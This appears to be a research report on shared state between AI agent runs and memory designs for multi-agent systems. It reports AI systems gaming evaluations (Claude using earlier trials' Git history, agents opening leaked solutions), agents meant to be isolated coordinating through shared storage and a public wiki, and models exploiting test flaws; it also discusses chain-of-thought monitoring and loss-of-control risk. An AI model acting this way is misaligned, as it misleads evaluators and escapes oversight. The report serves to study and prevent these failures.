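Sessions that continue one software project share files on purpose, but people who test agents usually want every run to start from the same clean state. In several published cases, runs that testers meant to keep separate shared storage that nobody had accounted for.

### Leftovers between trials

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a test task a trial. Agents' outputs vary, so testers run several trials of each task and often assume in their calculations that the trials are independent. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, it has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding in all of three independent trials and a 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, chance of succeeding in at least one. But if the first trial leaves its files behind and the later agents copy them, all three trials succeed or all three fail, and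 both probabilities become 75%. The agent then looks more consistent than it is, and running three trials makes it no more likely to succeed at least once than running one.

Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Leftovers can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on certain tasks by examining the Git history from previous trials, which can show a new agent how earlier ones approached the same problem. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks this affected or how much it raised the scores. Carlini's compiler agents, by contrast, needed such a history to build on each other's work.

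Trials can also have correlated results without influencing each other. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Trials that each have the same tight memory limit may all fail the same task without causing one another to fail. But if the trials share one pool of memory, one agent can use it up and make another's trial fail, which breaks isolation just as a single budget for a whole question tree would.

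The usual remedy is to reset the environment. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tell developers to clear all old data and state before each new task. Their example is KernelBench, which left correct answers in GPU memory, where agents could access them. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), each task runs in a new container, which records changes in a separate layer on top of a shared base image. After grading, the system destroys the container and discards that layer, so the next task starts from the unchanged base.

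Even a careful reset can fail if it happens before an earlier run's changes have finished. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) ran pairs of scripted runs that used the same service. The first run asked the service to change a value and then ended. The second run set the value it needed, but in 150 of 200 pairs the first run's change arrived afterwards and replaced it. This never happened when each run stored its value under a different name, or when the researchers waited for the first change to finish before restoring and checking the value.

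The figure of 150 follows from the design, because the researchers used four delays equally often, one of them zero, and the first run affected the second at every delay above zero. They used fixed actions instead of a model and point out that the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is. But it shows a mistake that testers could easily make. In the contract case, an agent might ask a document service to replace a glossary entry just before its run ends. If the tester restores the glossary before the service acts on the request, the next run could still receive the first agent's definition.

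### Search queries that became web pages

Testers can reset their own machines, but not the public web. In March 2026, Anthropic published a post about Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test made up of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model links to the post. Anthropic found that some shopping sites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages, which search engines can list, so agents' queries stayed online and later agents came across them.

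A page left by an earlier agent's search can be informative even if it doesn't contain the answer, because the query in its address may show how that agent broke up the question or which answer it was considering. One agent correctly concluded that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle and that the pages they had left were not real matches.

An agent can thus write to a store while using a tool its developers consider read-only. Ought's argument for letting workers query Google treated it as a fixed reference book, so the argument fails if a query adds a page. If the worker checking price rises typed "supplier X price increase after three-year renewal" into such a site, the worker checking renewal could later find those words through an ordinary search.

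Anthropic observed that agents left these traces and that later agents encountered them, but the idea that agents could coordinate this way is speculation. One version compares the pages to the scent trails ants leave for each other. Agents given the same question are likely to think of similar queries, so they might keep arriving at the same pages and build on what earlier agents tried. But an agent that learns someone has already searched for a phrase doesn't learn whether the search helped. Researchers could test the idea by showing the pages to some agents but not others, then comparing their search routes and success rates.

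Agents have since used a public wiki as a shared message board, which OpenAI acknowledged, according to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). This makes deliberate communication through public websites more than a hypothetical concern. It doesn't show that agents would use search pages in the same way, because a wiki is built for people to leave text for others.

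*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) recommends testing research agents on an isolated collection of documents instead of the live web. The paper is about agents finding leaked answers, but an isolated collection would also keep their queries from becoming public pages. Testers would still need to check the collection's search tool, since a list of popular or recent searches would recreate the problem on a smaller scale. They would also learn less about how the agents perform on the real web.

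### Stores that nobody counted

Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through shared storage. Casheekar and Tangirala recount a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which one agent left instructions and other material that later runs found and used.

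The four questions about any store are fairly easy to answer for most of these once someone has noticed them:

| Store | Who wrote to it? | Who could read it? | Could later runs change it? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and Git history left after a trial | The agent in that trial | Agents in later trials in the same environment | Usually | Until someone restored the environment |
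| Pages made from search queries | Any agent that searched the site | Anyone who found the page | They could add pages with new queries | Indefinitely, as far as anyone knows |
| The service in Casheekar and Tangirala's test | The first run | The second run | Yes | Until a reset that came after the last pending change |

Shared state is hard to notice. A tester who checks only the agents' notes and memory directory will be reassured about those and miss the search tool. It is safer to ask, for each action an agent can take, what remains afterwards and which other runs could observe it. That would reveal search queries, unfinished requests and version histories, none of which anyone set up as a memory for agents.

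Testers can also look for a store they have missed by running the same tasks in a different order. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, warns that tasks may inherit hidden state from earlier ones and that results then depend on the order of the tasks. In Casheekar and Tangirala's test, when the second run went first instead, it was no longer affected in any of the 200 pairs. But a model's results vary anyway, so testers may need many repetitions to distinguish an effect of order from chance.

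Runs in separate containers can still pass information to each other. Wu and colleagues looked for unintended links between runs in 14 publicly documented set-ups for running agents. In one default set-up, they passed three newly created markers from one container to another over a network. A similar attempt failed in a set-up that gives each run its own network. The researchers told the receiving side where to look, so the test does not show that an agent would discover the link by itself.

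*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents that work over several sessions, explicitly limits its claim of isolation to files. The files used for scoring were absent from the agents' containers, and if the system couldn't set up this isolation, it recorded a failure instead of running the agent. The claim excludes the network because the containers needed a connection to reach the model, and only an instruction in the prompt told agents not to use it for anything else.

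Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten agent tests. Eight clearly described what the testers reset or deliberately kept, but only three included explicit evidence for counting the runs as separate. Six didn't cover what happened to operations still unfinished when a run ended. One person did the coding. The review measures documentation rather than how many tests have leaks, since some testers may have safeguards they haven't described.

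### How often a channel matters

One well-documented case is enough to show that a channel exists, but estimating how often the channel matters also requires counting the runs in which agents could have used the same store and didn't, or used it without affecting the result. Published cases are a biased sample too, since people are more likely to write up striking incidents than uneventful tests. Casheekar and Tangirala similarly say that the OpenAI and AI Security Institute incidents don't show how often the same problem occurs elsewhere.

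Counting the possible channels between runs doesn't show whether agents used them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) distinguishes between a test that exposes a shortcut, an agent that uses it, and a score that is inflated as a result. In an audit of 36 tasks, 24 exposed a shortcut, mostly because of how the test was run and scored or because agents could reach hidden state. The audit required separate evidence to conclude that an agent had used a shortcut.

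Researchers can estimate the effect of a store by removing it and running the test again. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) did this with SWE-Bench-Pro, a test in which agents try to solve problems from real software projects. The public version contained Git history from after each problem arose, including the project's own solution. This history came with the test rather than from earlier trials, but agents could reach it in much the same way as the history in Anthropic's internal tests.

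| Model | Drop in score after removing the later history | Share of tasks in which the agent opened the solution directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.87 points (from 57.45% to 50.58%) | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.66 points | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.32 points | 5.33% |

The other models' scores stayed flat or changed no more than chance would explain. The same store therefore affected some models a lot and others hardly at all, mainly because they differed in how often they looked at it. GPT-5.4 opened the solution slightly more often than Opus 4.6 but lost fewer points without it, perhaps because it could solve more of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 lost more points than its direct views of the solution can explain. It may also have seen the solution in longer listings of the history, which also contained it, and some of the drop may be noise.

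The effect also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told models to inspect the Git history, the leak raised the score of Qwen3.6 27B by about 17% and that of Qwen3-Coder Next by about 21%, compared with the cleaned version. A small change to the prompt can therefore make leftover data important even if agents mostly ignored it before, so low use in one test is weak evidence of low use in another.

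Published transcripts let outsiders look for the same problem afterwards. NIST, the US standards agency, cites SWE-bench, another test based on software projects, whose organisers publish logs of the agents' runs. When people discovered that agents could exploit the Git history there too, others could use the logs to assess how much this had affected the rankings. Searching for pages made from queries would require logs of every query and every page an agent opened, but many commercial research agents return only a summary and a list of sources.

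Even then, an agent may not act on what it reads. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios in which an agent took over unfinished work that was already heading towards a prohibited action. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out such actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases after receiving the unsafe work. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to do so after receiving the unsafe work than when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result. But the researchers generated the unsafe work with a modified model and inserted it as the agent's own earlier activity. An agent that finds someone else's note in a leftover file or on a web page may be less likely to continue the work it describes.

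## Append-only, read-only and subtree-scoped memory

Once developers know about a store, they can limit who writes to it, who reads it, or what happens to old entries, instead of removing it or leaving it open. A simple way to compare these restrictions is to count the routes between workers that each one leaves open.

### Counting the routes

For each ordered pair of workers in the contract example, we can ask whether the first can write something that the second reads directly from the store. Fifteen workers make 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs. This is twice the earlier figure of 105 for a shared file, which counted the price worker and the renewal worker, for example, as one pair rather than two.

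- With a read-only common input, someone outside the tree fixes the contents before the first worker starts, and nobody can change them until the last worker has finished. No worker writes anything, so there are 0 pairs.
- With subtree-scoped memory, every worker can leave notes, but a worker can read only the notes of the workers below it. The top worker has 14 others below it, the next two have 6 each, the next four have 2 each and the last eight have none. That makes 14 + 2 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 34 pairs.
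- With an append-only log, every worker can add entries and read all the earlier ones, but nobody can change or delete any. If the workers run once each, one after another, the second can read one worker's entries, the third can read two workers' entries, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 pairs.
- With an open read-write store and repeated turns, every worker can eventually read what any other wrote, which makes all 210 pairs.

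Of the 34 pairs of workers in the subtree design, 14 are already connected because every worker except the top one sends its answer to a parent. The other 20 are new routes that each skip at least one worker. For example, the top worker can read the price worker's notes without going through the two workers between them.

The gap between 105 and 210 comes from the number of turns, not from the ban on edits. If workers returned to the log for second turns, the log would also join all 210 pairs. A real question tree falls in between, because a parent can write to the log before it asks a question and read the log again after the answer arrives. If the system handles one question at a time, the log joins the 34 pairs of a worker and another below it in both directions and the remaining 71 pairs in one direction, for a total of 2 × 34 + 71 = 139.

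The counts indicate how many workers a misleading note from the price worker could reach directly, but they don't measure how much passes along each route. One such note can be enough to spoil a review. With read-only input, the price worker can't leave a note. With subtree scoping, three workers could read its note, all of them above the price worker. With the log, every later worker could read it.

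### Input that nobody can change

The contract, which only the company's lawyer can edit, is an input of this kind. It preserves step isolation, and workers find the same text regardless of the order in which they open it. Each worker still sees a limited amount of text at a time but can choose any clause, so the price worker could work out what the others are probably checking. The contract doesn't record what the workers do, so a complete history needs a separate log. Workers leave no edits to undo, but correcting a mistake in the contract means rerunning every worker that may have relied on it.

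The typical failure is a bad input that misleads every worker that reads it. If the lawyer's glossary wrongly defines "renewal" as signing a new contract, all the workers that consult it may agree that nothing renews automatically. The parents then see no contradiction, as with the shared glossary discussed earlier.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system whose main agent launches subagents to process parts of a document in parallel. The system's largest recurring cost comes from each subagent rereading the shared text. Prompt caching can reduce this cost because the text is identical each time. The paper cites earlier work in which caching cut token costs by up to 80% on long tasks, but it doesn't measure the saving in its own system.

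Splitting up a large input can still be cheaper than giving all of it to one model. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model calls itself on parts of an input too long for its context window. On one set of research questions, GPT-5 calling itself this way cost $0.99 per question on average. Feeding all 6 to 11 million tokens to the smaller GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The recursive version also beat methods based on summaries or retrieval by over 29%. The experiment didn't test whether the calls influenced one another.

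### Notes that only the workers above can read

Ought proposed something close to subtree-scoped memory because no worker in a question tree sees the whole tree. A worker could use a "reflect" command to get a pointer to the record of the work below it, then ask new workers to examine that record. Ought's example question is whether any step searched through more than a million possibilities.

This arrangement fails a strict isolation test because of the 20 new routes, but it still prevents workers in different branches from reading each other's notes. A message from the price worker to the renewal worker must pass through the top worker and then down through two others, so there are three workers that could stop it, compared with five in a clean tree.

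It also makes mistakes easier to contain. If the price worker's notes are wrong, the system can discard them and rerun that worker, then recheck the three workers above it and anything they asked afterwards. Results don't depend on timing if each worker finishes before anyone above reads its notes. But the top worker's view can become very large, since it may include notes from up to 14 workers. The price worker could also write a persuasive note that the top worker reads before the payments worker can discount it.

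Workers also can't use what others at their level have learned. If the payments worker has found the definition of "delivery date", the liability worker has to look for it again unless a parent passes it on. Ought considered letting "reflect" cover the workers above as well, so that a child could work out which unit of measurement its parent wanted. That would add 34 routes in the other direction, for a total of 68. Ought offered only arguments for the command, and doubted whether workers who each see a small part could reason well about a large computation.

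*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the system keeps a complete record but copies only a child's answer, not its working, into the parent's context. This leaves only the 14 routes for answers. Yang and colleagues point out that mistakes in the working then can't affect the parent or other children, although a mistake in the answer still can.

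*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest practical test. Its system lets a coding agent mark the start and end of a subtask. When a subtask ends, the system replaces its details in the model's context with a short result, but keeps the details in a tree. For example, an agent updating part of a program might check whether it compiles, then continue with the result "targeted crates compile" instead of pages of compiler output.

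Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers compared this with ordinary Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and with a version that gave every subtask to a new subagent:

| Arrangement | Milestones completed, out of 98 | Cost relative to Spine |
|---|---|---|
| Spine | 19 | 1 |
| Recursive subagents | 17 | about 3.8 |
| Ordinary Codex | 14 | about 1.5 |

The relative costs follow from the reported savings of 73.7% and 32.4%. Much of the subagents' extra cost came from coordination. On one milestone, the parent made 12 calls just to wait for results and tried 14 times to create a child, and a limit on the number of agents blocked three of those attempts. When the system only compressed the history, the agent reread files it had already inspected. After the system summarised its inspection of nine source files, the agent reread parts of seven, and later returned to seven again.

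The difference of two milestones between Spine and subagents could easily be chance, but the difference in cost is large and gives developers a reason to avoid separate workers. Spine normally runs one agent, which still sees the unfinished parent task while working on a subtask and edits the same files throughout. The experiment therefore supports dropping the details of finished work, but it doesn't test whether doing so blocks unwanted influence.

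### Logs that only grow

An append-only log can preserve every entry, which makes it useful for finding out what went wrong. It doesn't record who read an entry unless the system logs reads too. In *L3M* (2026), a single process adds all the entries, and a fixed function of the log determines what the model sees. An investigator can therefore reconstruct the model's context at each step, which Anthropic's log alone didn't allow.

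Isolation is much weaker. With 105 routes, the price worker can write to the renewal worker without any parent handling the message. The log also keeps growing, so workers must either read more and more or rely on something to select entries. If workers write in parallel, what each one reads depends on timing.

The ban on deletion also preserves errors. If a worker writes "The supplier always accepts a liability cap" and later adds a correction, a new worker may see only the first entry, or see both and follow the wrong one, as models sometimes did in the experiments on long-term memory. An append-only log can pass a plan between workers just as well as an editable one, since each worker only has to add the next step for another to read. The universality results showed that a series of workers can carry out a long computation without overwriting anything.

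*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compared a fixed memory with several that grew. One agent answered questions about health records, another planned routes for a car and a third classified attacks on computer networks. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records of past tasks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards.

| Memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
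|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Adds every finished task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Adds tasks that a model judges successful | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Adds tasks that match the known right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, although the difference on network attacks was only three tasks out of 1,200. But the health records agent scored more than twice as high when it could save correct work as it did with a fixed memory. That best result depended on knowing the right answers, which an agent in normal use doesn't have. When a model judged the work instead, the driving agent did worse than with a fixed memory.

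Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results also helped when the system knew the right answers, raising the score on network attacks from 63.33% to 67.67%. When the system relied on a model's judgement instead, deletion lowered the score from 60.67% to 53.08%. A strictly append-only memory rules out both the gain and the loss because it never deletes records.

Logs are better suited to recovery. In *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), an agent must record each action before carrying it out. After a crash, it can read the log to find out what it was doing, inspect its surroundings, and then either finish the action or try to reverse it. In one test, a program was calculating file checksums very slowly, and an agent wrote a replacement that ran 290 times faster. The speed-up came mainly from the better program, but the log let the agent continue without repeating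 any finished work.

Reversing an action is much less certain. An agent that has deleted live data can't restore it by removing a line from a log, and a model has to improvise a remedy for actions that nobody planned to reverse. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that recovery will leave a clean state. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes branching from any earlier event, so that a run can continue from a point before a mistake. This resets the agent's records but not the outside world. The paper describes its contribution as architectural and makes no empirical claims about performance.

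Designers can keep a complete history without opening 105 routes by separating the right to add entries from the right to read them. *LogAct* sets both rights for each type of entry. A question tree could use this to let only an auditor read the log, which would close all 105 routes. But this would also prevent agents from learning from each other's logs. When six agents in *LogAct* could inspect each other's logs, they did 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens.

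### When shared writes don't depend on timing

Under certain conditions, workers can write to the same place in parallel without timing affecting the result. Kuper and Newton (2013), in *LVars*, worked out a set of conditions for ordinary parallel programs. An LVar is a shared variable whose possible values form a lattice, meaning roughly that the values have an order from less to more information and that any two can be combined. If the variable holds *d* and a worker writes *e*, the new value is

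*d* ⊔ *e*,

the smallest value that includes the information in both. Since *d* ⊔ *e* = *e* ⊔ *d*, it doesn't matter which write comes first.

Suppose the workers keep a set of clauses that need a lawyer's attention. If one adds clause 12 and another adds clause 14, the result is {12, 14} whichever worker writes first. A variable for the notice period, however, can have only one correct value. If one worker writes 12 months and another writes 6, the only value above both is a special error value. The program then reports an error regardless of the order of the writes, rather than keeping the later figure.

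Reads must be restricted too, because a worker that looked at the whole set could see {12} or {12, 14} depending on when it looked. An LVar therefore allows only threshold reads. The reader names certain values in advance and waits until the variable reaches or passes one of them. It then learns which one, but not what else the variable contains. Any two of the named values must be incompatible.

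A worker can therefore wait until someone flags clause 12. It can't wait for either 12 or 14 and find out which came first, because both may end up in the set. It can't check whether clause 12 is missing, because someone may still add it. Kuper and Newton prove that under these rules all completed runs of a program end the same way, either with the same result or with an error.

Free-text notes seldom meet these conditions. A log shows the order of the notes, and a model may give the latest one more weight. Storing them as an unordered set would solve that, but a worker would still read only the notes written so far and might draw conclusions from what was missing. If the renewal worker finds no warning about prices, it can't tell whether the price worker found nothing or hasn't finished. Two notes with different notice periods won't trigger an error, because the program handles both only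 as text.

Developers could make every step finish writing before any step reads, then always show the notes in the same order. This would remove the effect of timing, but reading would have to wait for the slowest step. The proof also holds only if a step always produces the same output from the same input, which isn't true of models that generate words partly at random.

Even a true LVar doesn't isolate workers. It is designed to link branches of a computation, so the price worker could still influence the renewal worker, though only in a repeatable way. Designers have to ensure separately that results are repeatable and that workers influence each other only through the parent.

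*Joining Forces* (Kuper and Newton) describes LVars as close cousins of convergent replicated data types. These are a kind of CRDT, which collaborative editors use to make everyone's copy end up identical whatever order the edits arrive in. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used a CRDT to let up to five agents write code in a single document. In 600 runs, half parallel and half sequential, the copies always converged without a failed merge, but the merged code could still contain duplicate declarations or incompatible types. An inspection of 60 runs suggested that about 5–10% had such conflicts. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the true rate is unclear.

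Working in parallel was between 21.1% faster and 39.4% slower, depending on the task. Some of the slowdown occurred because the parallel agents wrote much more code. Agreement about the text therefore doesn't guarantee that the code works or that the agents save time.

### Separate working copies

Another approach, which Kuper and Newton also mention, is to give parallel tasks no shared state. Coding agents can do this with Git worktrees, separate working directories for the same project. Agents don't see each other's unfinished work, and changes reach the common version only through a merge. In the contract case, each worker would edit its own copy of the glossary, and someone would later decide which changes to accept.

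Geng and Neubig (2026) tested this in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* with a manager agent and several "engineer" agents. The engineers ran tests on their own copies before submitting their work, and resolved any conflicts with the shared version. For comparison, the researchers put the whole team in one workspace and told the engineers not to interfere with each other. In one benchmark, the agents had to reproduce research papers, and in the other they had to write Python libraries.

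| Arrangement | Research papers | Python libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Team in one workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Team with separate copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Both teams had a manager and engineers and differed mainly in their workspace, a comparison missing from Anthropic's and Cursor's reports. The team with separate copies scored higher and needed slightly fewer steps. Compared with a single agent, however, it cost about twice as much on the papers and four times as much on the libraries, and it took longer on both.

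Variation between runs makes the size of the benefit uncertain. On one library, two runs with separate copies passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. The manager assigned an engineer to a crucial file only in the better run.

On eight of the libraries, having the manager review the code in every round raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2% but increased the running time by 64%. The main experiments relied on the engineers' own tests, so they measure the effect of separate copies with less review than a safety case would probably need.

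Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, found that separate copies can do harm if nobody reconciles them. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a financial ledger, and the same model scored the results from 0 to 1. Two agents with separate copies scored 0.456 when a program combined their files and kept the later version of any file both had written. This merge often replaced one agent's main server file with the other's, so half of a working design could disappear. A single agent scored 0.544 in the same time. Two agents in a shared workspace scored 0.575, and adding file claims, an append-only message log and instructions for working together raised this to 0.669.

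The score of 0.669 comes from only 14 runs on one task, and quality declined with more than two agents. The two experiments are still compatible, because separate copies helped when agents tested and reconciled the changes and hurt when a program chose between files by timestamp.

Separate worktrees can also save time when agents explore independent ideas. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) ran four agents in parallel this way and finished 3.2 to 3.9 times faster than its estimate for running them one at a time.

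*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that agents working in separate worktrees still share databases, network ports and outside services unless someone separates those too. Once a change is in the common version, anyone who starts from that version can read it, including any misleading comment the reviewer missed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) adds that separate workspaces don't guarantee that the pieces will fit together. The workers could produce two glossary entries that are each correct but make the contract confusing when combined.

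### Single-use pointers

Copies don't work for something that exists only once, such as a conversation with the supplier. A system can keep an old version of a document, but it can't undo an email the supplier has already received. Ought suggested handling this with a pointer that nobody can copy.

Suppose the top worker holds &1, a pointer to the supplier, and passes it to the payments worker. The top worker then loses access to the supplier. The payments worker asks the supplier about a limit on price rises, which uses up &1. The reply arrives with a new pointer, &2, which the payments worker can use for a follow-up question or hand back with its answer. The termination worker can't contact the supplier until the top worker has &2 and passes it on.

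Only one worker at a time can therefore act on the conversation, and the right to do so moves along the tree. The messages also have a definite order, but the supplier remembers them. If the payments worker mentions that the company must sign by Friday, the supplier may be less flexible when the termination worker writes later. If all fifteen workers sent one message each, every earlier worker could influence every later one this way, which gives 105 pairs again. The pointer also can't undo a message, and it offers no protection if workers can reach the supplier another way.

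Ought's alternative was to keep the workers from interacting with the supplier directly. The system gives them a pointer to the transcript so far and asks what message to send next. It sends their answer to the supplier, adds the reply to the transcript and runs the whole tree again. The transcript is read-only during each run, so workers can't use it to pass information to each other. Each message requires a full run unless the system can reuse earlier work. Ought presented both methods as ideas and reported no tests of either.

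### The designs compared

The counts for the log and the open store assume the schedules described at the start. The description "independent of timing" does not account for random variation in the models' output.

| | Read-only input | Subtree-scoped notes | Append-only log | Open read-write store | Separate copies, merged after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs | 0 | 34, of which answers already join 14 | 105 | 210 | 0 before a merge; merged work can reach anyone who starts from it |
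| Bounded view | Amount limited, but any part is open | Yes at the bottom, weaker towards the top | Weakens as the log grows | Weak | Yes until the worker loads merged changes |
| Influence through the parent | Yes | Between branches, but notes can skip levels on the way up | No | No | Only if parents review the merges |
| Independent of timing | Yes | Yes, if workers finish before anyone reads their notes | Only with a fixed order | No | No, if the order of merges varies |
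| Complete history | Needs a separate log | Yes, if the system keeps the notes | Yes for entries, not for reads | No, unless it keeps old versions | Yes for submitted versions |
| Ability to undo | Correct the input and rerun | Discard one subtree and recheck the workers above | Add a correction or branch from an earlier point | Poor without old versions | Reject the change, or restore an earlier version |
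| Typical failure | One bad input misleads everyone | Workers repeat each other's searches; a persuasive note skips a parent | Errors remain and plans carry forward | Workers overwrite or mislead each other | Pieces conflict, or a careless merge discards work |
| Evidence | Tests of accuracy and cost | Tests of related designs that pass up only results; "reflect" only argued for | Tests of memory, recovery and efficiency; branching only argued for | Coding tests in shared workspaces | Coding tests, with gains after testing and a loss after automatic merging |

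## Whether a readable memory makes up for lost isolation

Restricting a store may cause workers to repeat each other's searches or lose useful notes. A designer could instead leave the store open and rely on people being able to read it. Anyone can open a file of notes, search it for "liability cap" and correct a wrong line, which is much harder to do with the numbers inside a model. If reviewers can see everything that passes between workers, it may matter less that some of it bypasses the parents.

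### Beliefs and plans in a file

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the most ambitious argument of this kind in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps files of ordinary sentences, which serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is a simulated town in which each character's program records observations, uses the model to pick out the important ones and writes a plan for the next day. One character, Sam Moore, starts a day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it seeking votes, and anyone can find out what he will do next by reading his plan.

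Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model that writes the plan remains opaque. But they think the agent's behaviour could still be explained by its beliefs and desires, just as people explain each other's behaviour without understanding the neurons involved. They also argue that a model whose weights stay fixed could pursue a long-term plan of its own only by storing information in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". A weaker model could grade each plan for danger, and the system could stop the agent whenever a plan failed that check.

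They illustrate the possible benefit with an existing estimate of the risk that humanity permanently loses control of human-level AI:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

They put the risk with language agents at 0.05%, or 1.9% on more modest assumptions. Most of the adjustments reflect their view that goals are easier to specify in plain language. Only the change to the third factor, from 0.4 to 0.04 or 0.2, depends on people being able to detect and disable dangerous agents by reading the agents' files. Changing that factor alone gives a risk of about 1% or 5%. All these inputs are judgements, so the calculation shows how much the argument would matter if it were right.

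Some of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reassurance is out of date. They assumed that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, but Anthropic's coding agents are told to read and update a progress file. A reader of their essay on the Alignment Forum also noted that Christiano had worried about the security of the underlying model in his own scheme and had proposed burdensome protections. The reader saw no similar discussion for language agents.

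Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) makes the narrower claim that limiting both opaque computation and uninterpretable intermediate state would make it easier to know what each part of a system is doing. Ought argues that this would also give models less room to build up extensive knowledge that people can't follow. It calls a system process-based if people understand how it divides a task and directly supervise the steps, and outcome-based if training optimises the whole system for its final results. A process for researching iron supplements could be to find studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and combine the rest.

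Shared notes in plain language fit half of this proposal because they make the intermediate state readable. But Ought also wanted each step to have its own meaning, which is harder to maintain when any worker can use any note. Ought also warned that end-to-end training can destroy the meaning of a system's parts. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program, has a part that looks like a model of the world, but training adjusted all the parts together to earn rewards, so that part doesn't have to describe the world in terms people can interpret. The same could happen to notes if training rewards whatever text leads to a correct final answer, as it did in Delethink and *InftyThink+*.

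### Text as working memory

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a technical reason to expect important reasoning to appear in text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and passes information from earlier layers to later ones. To feed a result from a late layer back into an early one, it has to write a token and read it again. A long enough chain of steps must therefore go through the text, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand this text. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the "externalized reasoning property".

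When each worker starts with an empty context, a plan that spans many workers has to be in the text they leave for each other, unless the system also passes on saved internal states.

Korbak and colleagues give examples of how reading models' written reasoning has already helped. Models that exploited a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack", and one that followed a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Researchers have also found broken tests by reading how models reasoned about them. But Korbak and colleagues call monitoring imperfect and recommend using it alongside other safety methods, because the text may omit relevant reasoning and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

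They also call the opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the text less legible, and new architectures could let models reason at length without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. They were more worried about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further than about Astra itself.

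OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring, which covers the model's written reasoning, as an additional layer of protection behind alignment. It also stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond that reasoning.

### Asking the tree about itself

Reading a question tree's whole record might take longer than doing the original task. Ought's "reflect" command gives a worker a pointer to the record, which would let workers divide up the reading too. A worker could check for very large searches, and could also ask what kinds of operation had used up the budget and receive a pointer to a breakdown.

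Reviewers could split up the work of finding the largest search in the tree. The first reviewer opens the top workspace, notes the size of any search there, and passes the pointers to the two halves of the tree to two other reviewers, who do the same. Each reviewer reports back the largest size it has found or been told, so the first reviewer ends up with the largest in the whole tree. No reviewer has to read more than one workspace and two short replies.

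Ought wanted "reflect" mainly for problems that no worker can see alone, such as the price and renewal clauses that are dangerous only in combination. The search for these problems is harder to divide among reviewers. If one reviewer summarises the half of the tree that deals with price rises and another summarises the half that deals with renewal, the reviewer at the top can notice the danger only if both summaries keep the right detail. The original workers had the same difficulty. Reviewers could instead compare every pair of the eight narrow answers, which takes 28 comparisons. But 1,000 answers would produce 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so someone would have to know which combinations were worth examining.

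Ought recognised the circularity. Workers who could reason well about a large computation could use that ability to fix whatever stopped them from solving hard problems in small pieces, but examining the computation might already require that ability. Until someone shows otherwise, "reflect" seems most useful for questions whose answers combine easily, such as totals and maximums.

### How well people and models find mistakes

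Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested whether reviewers can find where an agent's run first went wrong. Two people independently read each run and marked the first decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Their agreement on the step was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disagreements. Six models then looked for the same step in the failed runs:

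| Type of run | Average number of steps | Best model found the exact step | Best model came within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
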